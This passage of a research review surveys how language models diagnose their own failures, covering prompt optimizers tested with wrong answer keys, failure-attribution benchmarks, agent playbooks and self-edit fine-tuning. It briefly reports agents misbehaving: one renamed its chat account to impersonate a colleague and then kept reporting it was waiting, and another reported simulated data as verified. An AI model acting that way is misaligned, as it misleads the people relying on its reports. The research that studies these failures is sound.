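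The invented errors worked about as well as the real ones. On a task about following directions, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.62 with either kind. On three other tasks, the best scores from real and invented errors differed by about one percentage point or less.

One possible reason is that GPT-4 was, as Ma and colleagues suggest, guessing from what it knew about this kind of task instead of working out what had gone wrong. On an object-counting task, it often complained that the prompt didn't say to count "a" or "an" as one. This complaint made up 12% of the feedback on Llama's invented errors, 20% on Llama's real errors and 23% on GPT-3.5's errors. GPT-4 sometimes made it even when the prompt already contained the instruction. In the second round of rewriting, 58% of the feedback repeated a point that GPT-4 had already made about the same prompt, and by the last round 98% did.

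The guesses could still be useful. After one or two rounds of feedback, Ma and colleagues stopped generating diagnoses and searched only through paraphrases of the revised prompts. On most tasks, the best of these beat the best paraphrases of the original prompt, so the feedback had helped. Even when the errors were invented, the search still chose among prompts by their true scores, so accurate information shaped the result, though not through the diagnosis.

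A correct diagnosis can also fail to improve a prompt because the target model ignores the prescribed fix. When the experimenters added a simple instruction to the prompts, such as to include the word "Alright", GPT-3.5 usually followed it less than 30% of the time. Llama followed it 52% of the time with the starting prompts and 25% after four rounds of additions.

### Wrong answer keys

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. The model answered the questions, diagnosed its own failures and rewrote the prompt. It worked from transcripts and an answer key, which any other model could also have read.

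They used three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions; Web of Lies, logic puzzles about who is telling the truth; and Multistep Arithmetic, which defines new mathematical operators. In the altered runs, they deliberately made the answer key wrong by moving each GPQA answer to the next option, making up random answers to the puzzles, and adding a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the arithmetic answers.

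Some runs replaced the old prompt with each new one without testing it. These runs matter most here because they had no search through candidates that could make up for a bad diagnosis. Other runs generated three candidates at a time and kept the best if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation questions. The table gives the main results.

| What Claude saw when it rewrote the prompt | Effect on test accuracy |
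|---|---|
| The prompt alone, with a request to rephrase it | No significant gain over the starting prompt |
| The prompt alone, with a request to improve it | Gains on GPQA and arithmetic, but not on the puzzles |
| Its answers, with no key | Worse than with a correct key on the puzzles in untested runs, with no significant loss elsewhere |
| Its answers, with a wrong key | No significant loss on any benchmark compared with a correct key |
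| Its answers, with a correct key | Better than a request to improve the prompt on the puzzles and arithmetic |

Melcer and colleagues think the gains came mainly from advice about the task's format and from general instructions, such as to reason step by step, avoid answering "unknown", and be concise enough to fit the length limit. An optimizer can produce such advice without having the right answer to any question.

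A longer run supports this explanation. After ten passes through the 30 training questions, accuracy on them was about the same as after one. When the answer key was wrong, the prompts also did not lead Claude to give the false answers. The feedback evidently added little information about individual questions to the prompt.

### What the null result can rule out

A comparison that finds no significant loss may be too small to detect one. For runs that did not test their candidates, each comparison used 30 runs per condition, and Melcer and colleagues calculated a 79% chance of detecting a large loss (0.8 standard deviations). For runs that did test their candidates, they had only five per condition and a 12% chance of detecting a loss that size, so the result for those runs is almost no evidence that wrong keys are harmless.

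In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated runs of the reflective optimizer GEPA with different random seeds. Test scores on the noisier benchmarks had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If Melcer's runs varied that much, a true loss of 3 or 4 points would often show up, but a loss of 1 or 2 points usually would not.

The comparison with a simple request to improve the prompt, however, shows that something in the feedback was useful. Feedback with a correct key did better than the simple request on the puzzles in untested runs, and on arithmetic in both kinds of run. The appendix also lists a difference on GPQA in untested runs (p = 0.0045) that meets the same significance threshold.

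These results are compatible because the two comparisons remove different things. A model asked only to improve a prompt is given neither the questions nor its own answers, while a model given a wrong answer key still has both. It can detect that it stopped halfway, gave up too early or left out the final answer without relying on the key. The experiments therefore support showing the optimizer real attempts at the task, but they give much less support to the claim that it needs correct information about which attempts failed and why.

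A third comparison tested whether writing out the diagnosis helps. In some runs, Claude explained how the answer should change, then how the prompt should change, and then wrote the new prompt. In others, it wrote the new prompt directly from the graded answers. Among untested runs, the separate diagnosis helped on the puzzles (p = 0.0037). On arithmetic, the direct method seemed to do better, but the difference fell short of the study's threshold. There was no clear difference on GPQA.

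### A false reason that raised the score

In another set of runs, Claude graded its own answers without the answer key and used the key only to improve the grading instructions. One of these runs produced an especially good prompt for the Web of Lies puzzles. Melcer and colleagues divided the prompt into eight sections, tested it with each section removed, and tested each section alone. The section that mattered was an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely because the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

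That statement is false, because in some of the puzzles it is impossible to tell whether a particular person is telling the truth, and "unknown" is the correct answer. The experimenters traced the instruction to a batch in which Claude had answered "unknown" to everything. According to the grader, all three people in one puzzle were telling the truth, although the status of one of them could not be determined. The next step correctly identified that Claude answered "unknown" too often, but led to the conclusion that it should never give that answer.

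The false rule raised accuracy because "unknown" is rarely the right answer, and Claude was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". When the optimizer was given the correct answer key, it had to allow for the questions where "unknown" was right, so it wrote milder instructions, such as trying several approaches before giving up. These instructions described the task more accurately, but Claude often followed them only partly and still answered "unknown" too soon.

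This is a real example of a false diagnosis with a fix that works. A developer who cared only about this benchmark might keep the prompt, but it would probably hurt performance on a set of puzzles where half the answers were "unknown".

### Which examples are worth diagnosing

An optimizer can't give useful feedback on every example. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback on failures with feedback on successes. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the questions, and a stronger model diagnosed the answers and rewrote the prompt. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, object counting and StrategyQA, whose questions each require several facts.

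| Examples used for feedback | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Successes only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Successes and failures | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Failures only | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Failures only, with a check for new errors | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

Feedback on successes was useless or harmful, perhaps because a model asked to improve on a correct answer has to find fault with something that worked. Feedback on failures can also do harm. In one case, it first raised accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%, but after 12 rounds the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. The rules and procedures added for hard cases got in the way on easy ones.

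STEVE guards against this by testing every candidate prompt on 20 examples that the starting prompt handled correctly. It accepts a candidate only if the improvement on hard cases outweighs a penalty for new errors. The final row of the table shows how much this check adds.

Xu and colleagues varied which examples the optimizer diagnosed, not whether the diagnoses were true, so their results don't contradict those of Ma and Melcer, whose optimizers always had an apparent failure to explain. An apparent failure may be enough for an optimizer to produce useful general advice, even if it explains the failure incorrectly.

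False attributions can do damage, though, when they lead to specific rules. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *GEPA-Curator*, give the example of an agent that can't buy an item because the website's purchase button is temporarily broken. An optimizer that attributes this failure to the prompt may tell the agent to look for other ways to buy things, which would be bad advice once the button works again.

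In their experiment, GEPA learned from 16 website tasks that a better prompt could fix, mixed with 16 others. When the others were easy, the agent ended up solving nearly all the fixable tasks. When the others were impossible or had unreliable grading, it never solved more than 12 of the 16 fixable tasks. Advice drawn from failures that no prompt could fix seems to have interfered with the useful lessons.

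Giving the optimizer better evidence for its diagnosis also helped. When Yu and colleagues showed it an earlier successful attempt at the same task alongside the failed one, the success rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, rose from 37.4% to 46.8%. Comparing the two attempts narrows down what went wrong, much as changing one part of a prompt does. Accurate diagnosis may matter more in these tasks than in Melcer's because general advice doesn't tell an agent how a particular app works.

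### Diagnoses that precede improvements

Another approach is to record which diagnoses are followed by better scores. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) built an optimizer that runs the prompt on a whole set of training cases. A critic model sees the correct answers and writes up to three diagnoses of each failure. The system then groups similar diagnoses, and the optimizer uses the most common groups to revise the prompt.

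When GPT-5 revised prompts for GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 55.5% to 68.4% on HotpotQA and from 72.3% to 84.0% on Formula, a set of financial calculations. The score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 58.1 to 70.5.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues sorted the diagnoses and the edits into ten topics each and counted which edits followed which diagnoses. On HotpotQA, errors in combining facts from several articles were more often followed by edits about tracing relationships between people and things, which suggests the optimizer was responding to the particular diagnosis. But edits about the exact form of the answer followed many kinds of failure, and on Formula, many different diagnoses led to similar precautions.

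The largest gains tended to follow diagnoses that the optimizer could turn into a definite rule, such as how much of a phrase to copy or which unit to use. Errors in reasoning lasted longest, often through several revisions.

These are associations, as Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge. A single revision changes several things at once, so every diagnosis behind it is linked to the whole change in score. They also measured the score changes on the training cases the optimizer had just read. To isolate the effect of one diagnosis, an experimenter would have to make only the edit it called for and test the new prompt on cases the optimizer had not read.

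### What the new instructions fix

Examining which failures disappear can show what a new prompt accomplished. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues checked this in October 2026 in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. They ran GEPA on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with Claude Opus 4.8 reading the failures and writing the prompts. On 250 held-out competition problems from MATH-500, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 0.852 to 0.908 and Qwen's from 0.828 to 0.904.

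DeepSeek's new prompt consisted largely of rules about the answer: give only the final answer, in the required box; use exact values instead of decimals; and write multiple-choice letters in a particular format. It also contained a few reminders about mathematics. The researchers examined every problem where DeepSeek's result changed:

| Change under the new prompt | Problems |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right: no readable answer before | 12 |
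| Wrong to right: equivalent answer in the wrong format before | 6 |
| Right to wrong: answer now missing or cut off | 3 |
| Right to wrong: different value | 1 |

In the 12 cases without a readable answer, DeepSeek had used up its 4,096 tokens before giving one. In the other six repairs, it had given the right answer in a form the grading program rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. The audit found no case in which the new prompt corrected demonstrably wrong mathematics.

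Claude may well have diagnosed these failures correctly. Missing and misformatted answers are real failures, and the rules address them directly. But a developer who saw accuracy rise by 5.6 points might wrongly conclude that the model had improved at mathematics. Giummarra and colleagues did not audit Qwen's improvement in the same way. Qwen fixed 22 problems and broke 3, with only one timeout under each prompt, so fewer timeouts can't explain its gain. Its new prompt also contained many formatting rules and examples for particular kinds of problem.

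A hand-written prompt that uses standard techniques and is left unchanged can serve as a control. It scored 0.872 with DeepSeek and 0.868 with Qwen, and GEPA scored 3.6 points higher with each model. That gap is the better estimate of how much reading the failures helped, though one hand-written prompt is a limited control.

GEPA did not improve either model on HotpotQA. For Qwen, it returned the starting prompt unchanged. It also found nothing better in an earlier pilot that began with a carefully written HotpotQA prompt. Even a perfect diagnosis can't raise the score much if the starting prompt is already close to the best possible for that model.

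### How luck can look like a good diagnosis

Giummarra and colleagues also estimated how much a search can appear to gain when none of its candidates is any better than the starting prompt. The best of *k* candidates will seem better by roughly:

apparent gain ≈ (σ ÷ √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here *n* is the number of cases used to compare prompts, and σ is the standard deviation, across cases, of the difference between two prompts' scores. For example, with σ = 0.24, 50 cases and 20 candidates, the apparent gain is about 8.3 percentage points. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats the candidates as independent. In a simulation, the typical gain was 6.2 points.

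Those numbers come from a run of SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a separate document of instructions. Its document for DeepSeek raised the score by 6.0 points on the 50 cases used to select it, but by only 0.4 points on the held-out problems. A developer who saw only the 6.0-point gain might have attributed it to the diagnoses behind the edits, when it was mostly luck.

An edit made for a plausible reason can pass such a test and still do worse on held-out questions. One of SkillOpt's edits for HotpotQA was an instruction for DeepSeek to include qualifying phrases, as in "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". The new document scored slightly higher on the selection cases but 6.2 points lower on the held-out questions, where the score measures word overlap with the reference answer. On the same benchmark, the optimizer in Fatahi Bayat's study produced nearly the opposite instruction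 for GPT-4.1, which was to copy the shortest possible answer and give numbers as digits only.

### Whether a model is its own best diagnostician

If a model had useful privileged access to its own failures, it should write better prompts for itself than an equally capable model could. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) come close to testing this in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, where they vary which model diagnoses each model's failures. They used GEPA to optimise prompts for deciding whether a clinical note contained a medical error, with GPT-5 and six Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

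GPT-5 wrote prompts for all seven models, and each Qwen model wrote prompts for itself and for every smaller Qwen model. After each wrong judgment, the model writing the prompt received the correct verdict and any erroneous sentence with its correction. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.669 to 0.785 with prompts it had written for itself.

On the validation notes, the best optimizer for a model was usually either GPT-5 or the model itself. GPT-5 and the largest Qwen model had to fit this pattern, because GPT-5 was optimized only by itself and the largest Qwen model only by GPT-5 and itself. Any evidence that a model may have some advantage in diagnosing its own failures therefore comes from the five smaller models, which larger Qwen models could also diagnose.

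Myles and colleagues also used the validation notes to choose the prompts, so some of the pattern may be luck. For the smallest model, prompts written by GPT-5 scored much worse on validation than prompts the model wrote itself. They suspect that the self-written prompts fitted the validation notes too closely. On the test notes, that model's accuracy barely changed, from 0.513 to 0.514. On test notes from the same source as the training notes, the gains were most consistent when GPT-5 was the optimizer.

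The improvement didn't require privileged access. With the original prompt, the models reported too many errors. Qwen3-32B reported errors in 76.2% of the correct notes from that source. The optimized prompts told the models to be conservative and to accept reasonable differences in medical practice. Anyone who counted the false alarms could have recommended these instructions.

No model in the study received a diagnosis from a weaker model or from an equally capable model of another family. Without those pairings, a model's success with its own prompts could reflect its ability, a preference for its own style of instruction, or knowledge of its own failures. A stricter test would give the same transcripts to two equally capable models and have each write prompts for itself and the other.

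When a separate model diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt, using a more capable one sometimes helps. In Fatahi Bayat's study of Reflective Prompt Tuning, GPT-4.1 averaged 74.3 across the three benchmarks with GPT-5 as the optimizer and 68.5 with the smaller GPT-5 mini. With GEPA, the averages for four different optimizers were all between 61.3 and 62.9. Reflective Prompt Tuning relies more on the diagnosis, which may explain why its results depended more on the optimizer. In the STEVE experiments, however, GPT-3.5 did better on a task about geometric shapes with prompts by GPT-4o (62.9%) than with prompts by GPT-5 (44.2%).

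### How to use the written reasons

An optimizer's reasons are useful as suggestions for what to try. They are easy to produce, and a wrong one does limited damage if the developer tests the resulting prompt properly. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this for models that write code. The optimizer reads the results of running the programs and proposes a new prompt. The method then decides whether to accept that prompt by scoring it on a second set of cases, with +1 for each repaired case and −1 for each newly broken one. Where there is enough data, it uses a third set to choose the final prompt.

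People can also inspect the reasons and the rules based on them. Someone who knows the Web of Lies puzzles could see that "unknown" is sometimes correct and reject the rule against that answer. Myles and colleagues suggest that clinicians review optimized prompts before using them. Reviewers can also look for details copied from the training cases. For instance, SkillOpt's mathematics document for DeepSeek contained a fact about distances in a regular octahedron that came from one training problem.

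Reading a prompt is a poor way to predict whether it will work. Zhao and colleagues tried to predict which of GEPA's merged prompts would pass its test, using 16 features of the text, including another model's judgment of its clarity. Their best score was 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. A new prompt therefore still needs to be tested, even when the reasons given for it are convincing.

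A developer who needs to know the cause of the failures, not just raise the score, has to test what the optimizer's diagnosis implies. If the optimizer blames a missing instruction, the developer can add only that instruction and see whether the predicted failures disappear while others remain. The developer can also give the optimizer a diagnosis from a different task and allow the same number of rewrites. If the resulting prompts work as well on held-out cases as those based on the original diagnosis, that diagnosis did not cause the improvement.

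## Diagnosing failures in long agent tasks

Many of the prompts in these experiments were for single questions, where a reader can take in the whole attempt at once. An agent may take dozens of steps with tools, and the mistake that ruins the task can come long before anything looks wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. If asked why the task failed, the agent could have truthfully answered that nobody had replied, without identifying the earlier mistake that caused the failure.

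Ordinary programs often stop with an error message at the point of failure, but agents can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) studied 1,794 runs by coding agents built on seven frontier models. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

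Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents that divided a task among themselves. In the typical run, the first fault came about a fifth of the way through. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of them. In one case, an agent checking results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused it, so the problem came back in another form. People have not yet checked a sample of Claude's annotations, so these counts are approximate.

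### Finding the decisive step

Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. The decisive step is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Most attribution methods have a model judge this from the transcript, without rerunning the task. The judge is usually a different model from the one that failed, so its score measures how well a failure can be diagnosed from the transcript, not whether a model has privileged access to the causes of its own failures.

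Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 by automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 by Magentic-One, a hand-built team. People labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best accuracy in the original study was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

Scores rose considerably in 2026. In June, *FALAT* (2026) reported finding the exact step in 46.0% of runs by the automatically assembled teams and 29.1% of runs by the hand-built team. In October, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reported identifying the correct agent in 72.3% of all 184 runs and the correct step in 52.7%, better than seven other methods. Newer judge models explain part of the progress. Deng and colleagues reran one of the 2025 methods, a binary search through the run, using three recent models, and it found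 the correct step in 32% to 38% of runs.

DeFA links each step's result to the later steps that used it. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of top films, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing it with a second ranking, and a later step reported five shared films instead of six. DeFA followed the links back from the wrong count to the comparison. When the experimenters removed the links showing how errors spread but let the judge choose among the same steps, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Even with the links, DeFA found the decisive step in only 17.2% of long runs, those with 33 to 130 steps.

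Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable disagreements with the labels. Claude placed the first fault at the labeled step in 40 of 88 Who&When runs and earlier in 37, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption. A judge that blamed the plan in those runs would be marked wrong.

Other labels miss faults outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the surrounding software printed a final answer after the crash that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the benchmark's label names an agent other than the orchestrator as the cause. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a text search, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. They also describe teams whose manager passed on a garbled or different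 task. Another agent on the team, asked to explain the failure, might find nothing wrong with its own work because it answered the question it received. Tools and tests also cause failures. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs on a tool-use benchmark because the agent had not caused them.

Researchers can be much more certain which step caused a failure when they plant the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then injects an error. The benchmark keeps only the runs that fail as a result (*ReCast*, 2026). DeFA found the injected step in up to 80.3% of 300 such runs.

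But injected errors can leave traces that natural errors don't. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words in each step. It scored each step separately, so it could not check one against another, yet it found the error in 95–100% of runs from the two agent systems that record their reasoning. On another benchmark, a similar classifier beat GPT-4.1 on injected errors, 65.7% to 48.1%, but lost on natural failures, 20.0% to 54.5%. DeFA's 52.7% on natural failures is therefore a better guide to its value for debugging than its 80.3% on injected ones.

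Better attribution can also lead to better fixes. In a method called Trace2Skill, a model reads records of earlier runs and revises a document of reusable advice. Deng and colleagues replaced only the part that analyzes failed runs with DeFA, so the original version serves as a control. In four comparisons, accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher with DeFA's diagnoses. A 6-point difference on 100 tasks could be luck, but all four comparisons favored DeFA.

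### Keeping a playbook of lessons

In Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), an agent keeps a written playbook of lessons from earlier tasks and uses it on later ones. The model's weights stay fixed, so everything the agent learns is in the playbook. One lesson might be that an app returns only the first page of search results unless the agent asks for more.

In a Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) tested ACE in a setting where the agent sees each task only once. This resembles work in which actions have lasting effects and a retry may be impossible. It also means the agent can't test a lesson on the task that prompted it, whereas GEPA reruns a revised prompt on the same cases.

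Hu first tested whether the optimizer, the part of the system that writes the playbook, could improve with experience. Two variants gave the optimizer a memory that it kept across tasks, and one of them started with experience from offline retries. On AppWorld, where related tasks reuse the same apps, neither variant reliably beat its ACE-style baseline. With a smaller model, the variant with a memory wrote a much longer playbook and did worse, which suggests that adding lessons without pruning them can hurt performance.

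The second experiment tested ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tool-use tasks. Agents with a playbook did not consistently outperform agents that learned nothing between tasks. One explanation is that lessons from one task rarely applied to the next, but the experiment could not show whether this was the reason.

Hu then built an automated workflow that used the benchmark's internal files and run records to audit 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 reports identified problems with the benchmark. In 35 of them, the evidence also supported a fault by the agent.

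These figures don't show that most of Toolathlon is defective, because Hu selected tasks that agents often failed, and defective tasks are more likely to be among them. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have a faulty checker that rejects every answer. If agents also often fail 10 of the 90 sound tasks, then half of the often-failed tasks are defective, although the overall rate is 10%. Estimating Toolathlon's defect rate would require auditing a random sample of all its tasks, including those agents usually pass.

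The audit shows that an agent can't tell from a failing score what to learn, or whether there is anything to learn. An agent that attributes every failure to its own mistakes may fill its playbook with corrections for mistakes it never made, as in the GEPA-Curator example of the broken purchase button. Hu did not establish that such lessons caused the poor results on Toolathlon.

### Matching the fix to the failure

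A diagnosis can also help by ruling out fixes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, built a system called DARC that chooses from a fixed library of recovery steps. It works as follows:

1. Run the agent on development tasks and measure visible signs of failure, such as invalid actions.
2. Identify the main kind of failure for that family of tasks, and exclude recovery steps that can't address it.
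3. Try the remaining steps on training tasks, and choose the sequence with the best balance of success and cost.
4. Keep that sequence unchanged during the test.

DARC does not need the agent to explain its failures, and it does not invent fixes. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent failed mainly by choosing invalid actions, so DARC ranked the available actions and showed it the best 12. In AppWorld, the agent lacked procedures for using the apps, so DARC supplied them. On financial data, the agent gave answers in the wrong format, so DARC retrieved one or two worked examples. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

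| | Agent alone | GEPA | ACE | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 40.1 | 61.4 | 52.2 | 91.9 |
| AppWorld | 18.3 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 74.9 |
| Financial data | 38.0 | 71.8 | 80.5 | 94.5 |

The lead was smaller with some other models. With Qwen3.5-27B on AppWorld, DARC averaged 79.5% and ACE 76.9%, and ACE did better on the harder half of the test. DARC also had the advantage of AppWorld's checker, which a deployed agent might lack. It moved on to its next recovery step only after the checker reported a failure, much as early self-correction experiments relied on answer keys.

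A comparison with deliberately mismatched recovery steps shows that the kind of fix matters. On financial data, the agent scored 37.8% with steps meant for another kind of failure, no better than it did alone. On AppWorld, it scored 70.2% with matched steps, 64.9% with mismatched ones and 61.9% with a generic playbook, but the margins of error overlap.

In other tests, the diagnosis did little by itself. On new ALFWorld tasks, the agent succeeded 39.6% of the time without help and 38.8% when it received only the diagnosis. Adding the ranked list of actions raised success to about 90%. Searching the whole library without the diagnosis was just as accurate on ALFWorld but required checking many more sequences. On financial data, retrieving a single worked example for every question scored 93.0%, nearly as high as DARC. The diagnosis reduced the search needed to find a good fix, but most of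 the improvement came from having that fix in the library.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

When an agent's tool call fails, the software usually adds the call and its error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this can make small models more likely to repeat the call. The tests used six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights in a simulated office with 12 tools. When the models had four possible next calls, their average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

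A developer might conclude that the models didn't understand the error. To test this, Gumaan also recorded the same call with a neutral reply that reported neither success nor failure. This splits the change in the log-probability of repeating the call into two parts:

total change = effect of the call's text + effect of the error message

The first part compares a transcript containing the call and the neutral reply with one that omits the call. The second compares the error message with the neutral reply. For the largest model, the parts were 11.67 and 2.24, totaling 13.91, so the text of the call accounted for about 84% of the increase. The figure for the whole study was 83%. Language models tend to copy text that is already in their context, which here included the failed call.

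Gumaan concludes that copying, not misunderstanding, is the problem. The evidence for copying is strong, but it doesn't show that the models understood the errors well. A model that used an error message well should become much less likely to repeat the call, which would make the second part strongly negative. In the simulated office, the second part was slightly positive, and telling the models that the call had succeeded instead of failed made little difference. In a program repair task, real error messages pushed the models only weakly away from the faulty code.

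The split still predicts which fixes will reduce repetition. Adding a hint that named the right argument to the error message had no detectable effect. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase. Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks:

| What the software did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one |
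|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and error message | 42% | 31% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% |
| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the attempt led to the most repetition because it restored the exact prompt that had produced the mistake, and the model always chose its most likely next word. Random sampling would weaken this effect. The instruction not to repeat calls raised the success rate without clearly reducing repetition, while the two fixes that reduced repetition most did not raise the success rate. In about 18% of its actions, this model wrote ordinary prose where the software expected a tool call, and none of these fixes addressed that problem.

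In Gumaan's tests, when an error message quoted the failed call a second time, the model became roughly twice as likely to repeat it. For small models, even an accurate self-diagnosis could therefore do harm if it quotes the failed call. Larger models within each family copied less, and the tests are not direct evidence about frontier agents.

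## Fixes that change the model's weights

A new prompt helps only while it is in the model's context, but a change to the weights carries over to every later conversation. In Gumaan's tests, the software had to handle each failed call again because the model's tendency to copy it stayed in the weights. Developers already fine-tune models to describe themselves. A more ambitious goal is for a model to make itself fail less, either by choosing its own training material or by editing its weights directly.

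### Training material that the model writes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced SEAL, which trains a model to write good material for its own fine-tuning. They call this material a self-edit. In the main experiment, the model learns facts from a short passage:

1. The model reads the passage and writes several self-edits, each a list of statements that follow from it.
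2. For each self-edit, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The self-edit that improves the answers most earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.

The software then fine-tunes the model on the rewarded self-edits, which makes the model more likely to write similar ones. The reward comes from an intervention test. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

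| Training material | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and statements by the model before SEAL training | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and statements by the model after SEAL training | 47.0% |

SEAL taught a small model to write training material, called self-edits, that was about as useful as GPT-4.1's. The lead was clearer when the model learned 200 passages at once. It scored 43.8% with its own material and 39.4% with GPT-4.1's. But a self-edit restates a passage, so the model never has to diagnose why it answered a question wrongly.

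In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train on a few examples of a visual puzzle, including the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies. The share of self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%, or from 8 to 29 out of 40 (five self-edits for each of eight test puzzles). Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best human-designed settings.

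Testing a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the software has to fine-tune and test a copy of the model. A round of 250 self-edits would take two to three hours if run one at a time. The method also needs questions with known answers. In addition, the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

SEAL's designers wrote the instruction that tells the model what kind of material to produce. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write that instruction too. Accuracy peaked at 45.1% with the model's own instructions, compared with 50.3% with the best human-written one, and the instructions it proposed quickly became similar to one another.

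### Practice aimed at a diagnosed weakness

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagEvo, a training system centered on diagnosis. A challenger model writes mathematics questions and a solver model learns to answer them. There is no answer key, so the solver answers each question 12 times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct.

A third model, the diagnostician, then compares an attempt that reached the majority answer with one that didn't. It finds the first point where their reasoning differs and describes the error in general terms. The challenger writes new questions that target the most frequent errors. Once the solver's answers to questions about an error agree at least 70% of the time on average, the system stops targeting that error directly.

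In one case, the solver was given the equation log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Both attempts reached x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one applied the requirement that x be greater than 5, which rules out the smaller value. The diagnostician recorded a failure to check solutions against the original restrictions. In a later question, the solver had to find the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. An early version of the solver accepted both 3 and −2, while a later version rejected −2.

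The diagnostician is a separate model that the training never changes, so this is not quite self-diagnosis. The "correct" attempt can also be wrong. When Wei and colleagues checked 200 questions in the fifth round, the solver's majority answer was right 75% of the time, so the diagnostician may sometimes have recorded correct reasoning as an error.

They also trained the solver without the diagnosis, which gives a control fix. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

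| How the challenger chose questions | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.4 | 33.2 |
| Freely, with no diagnosis | 69.5 | 37.2 |
| Only from diagnosed errors | 70.1 | 37.6 |
| A mixture of both | 72.3 | 38.8 |

In mathematics, the full system gained 8.9 points, and practice without any diagnosis gained 6.1. The diagnosis and the components around it accounted for the other 2.8 points. About half of that gain disappeared when the challenger stopped combining a current weakness with a related skill that the solver had mastered. Using a diagnostician with 235 billion weights instead of 4 billion added only 1 point. These comparisons don't show whether the diagnoses had to be true, because none of them tested false ones, as Ma and Melcer did with prompts.

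*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gives some support to targeted practice, using a different method that diagnoses weaknesses by counting failures and doesn't require models to explain them. It scored models' answers on about 20,000 grading criteria in finance and law, grouped the criteria by skill and found the skills with the lowest pass rates. It then fine-tuned each model on about 1,000 examples targeting those skills and, as a control, on the same number of examples based on randomly chosen questions from the same field. The targeted examples gave the best average on new finance tests for all four models, and on new legal tests for three of the four.

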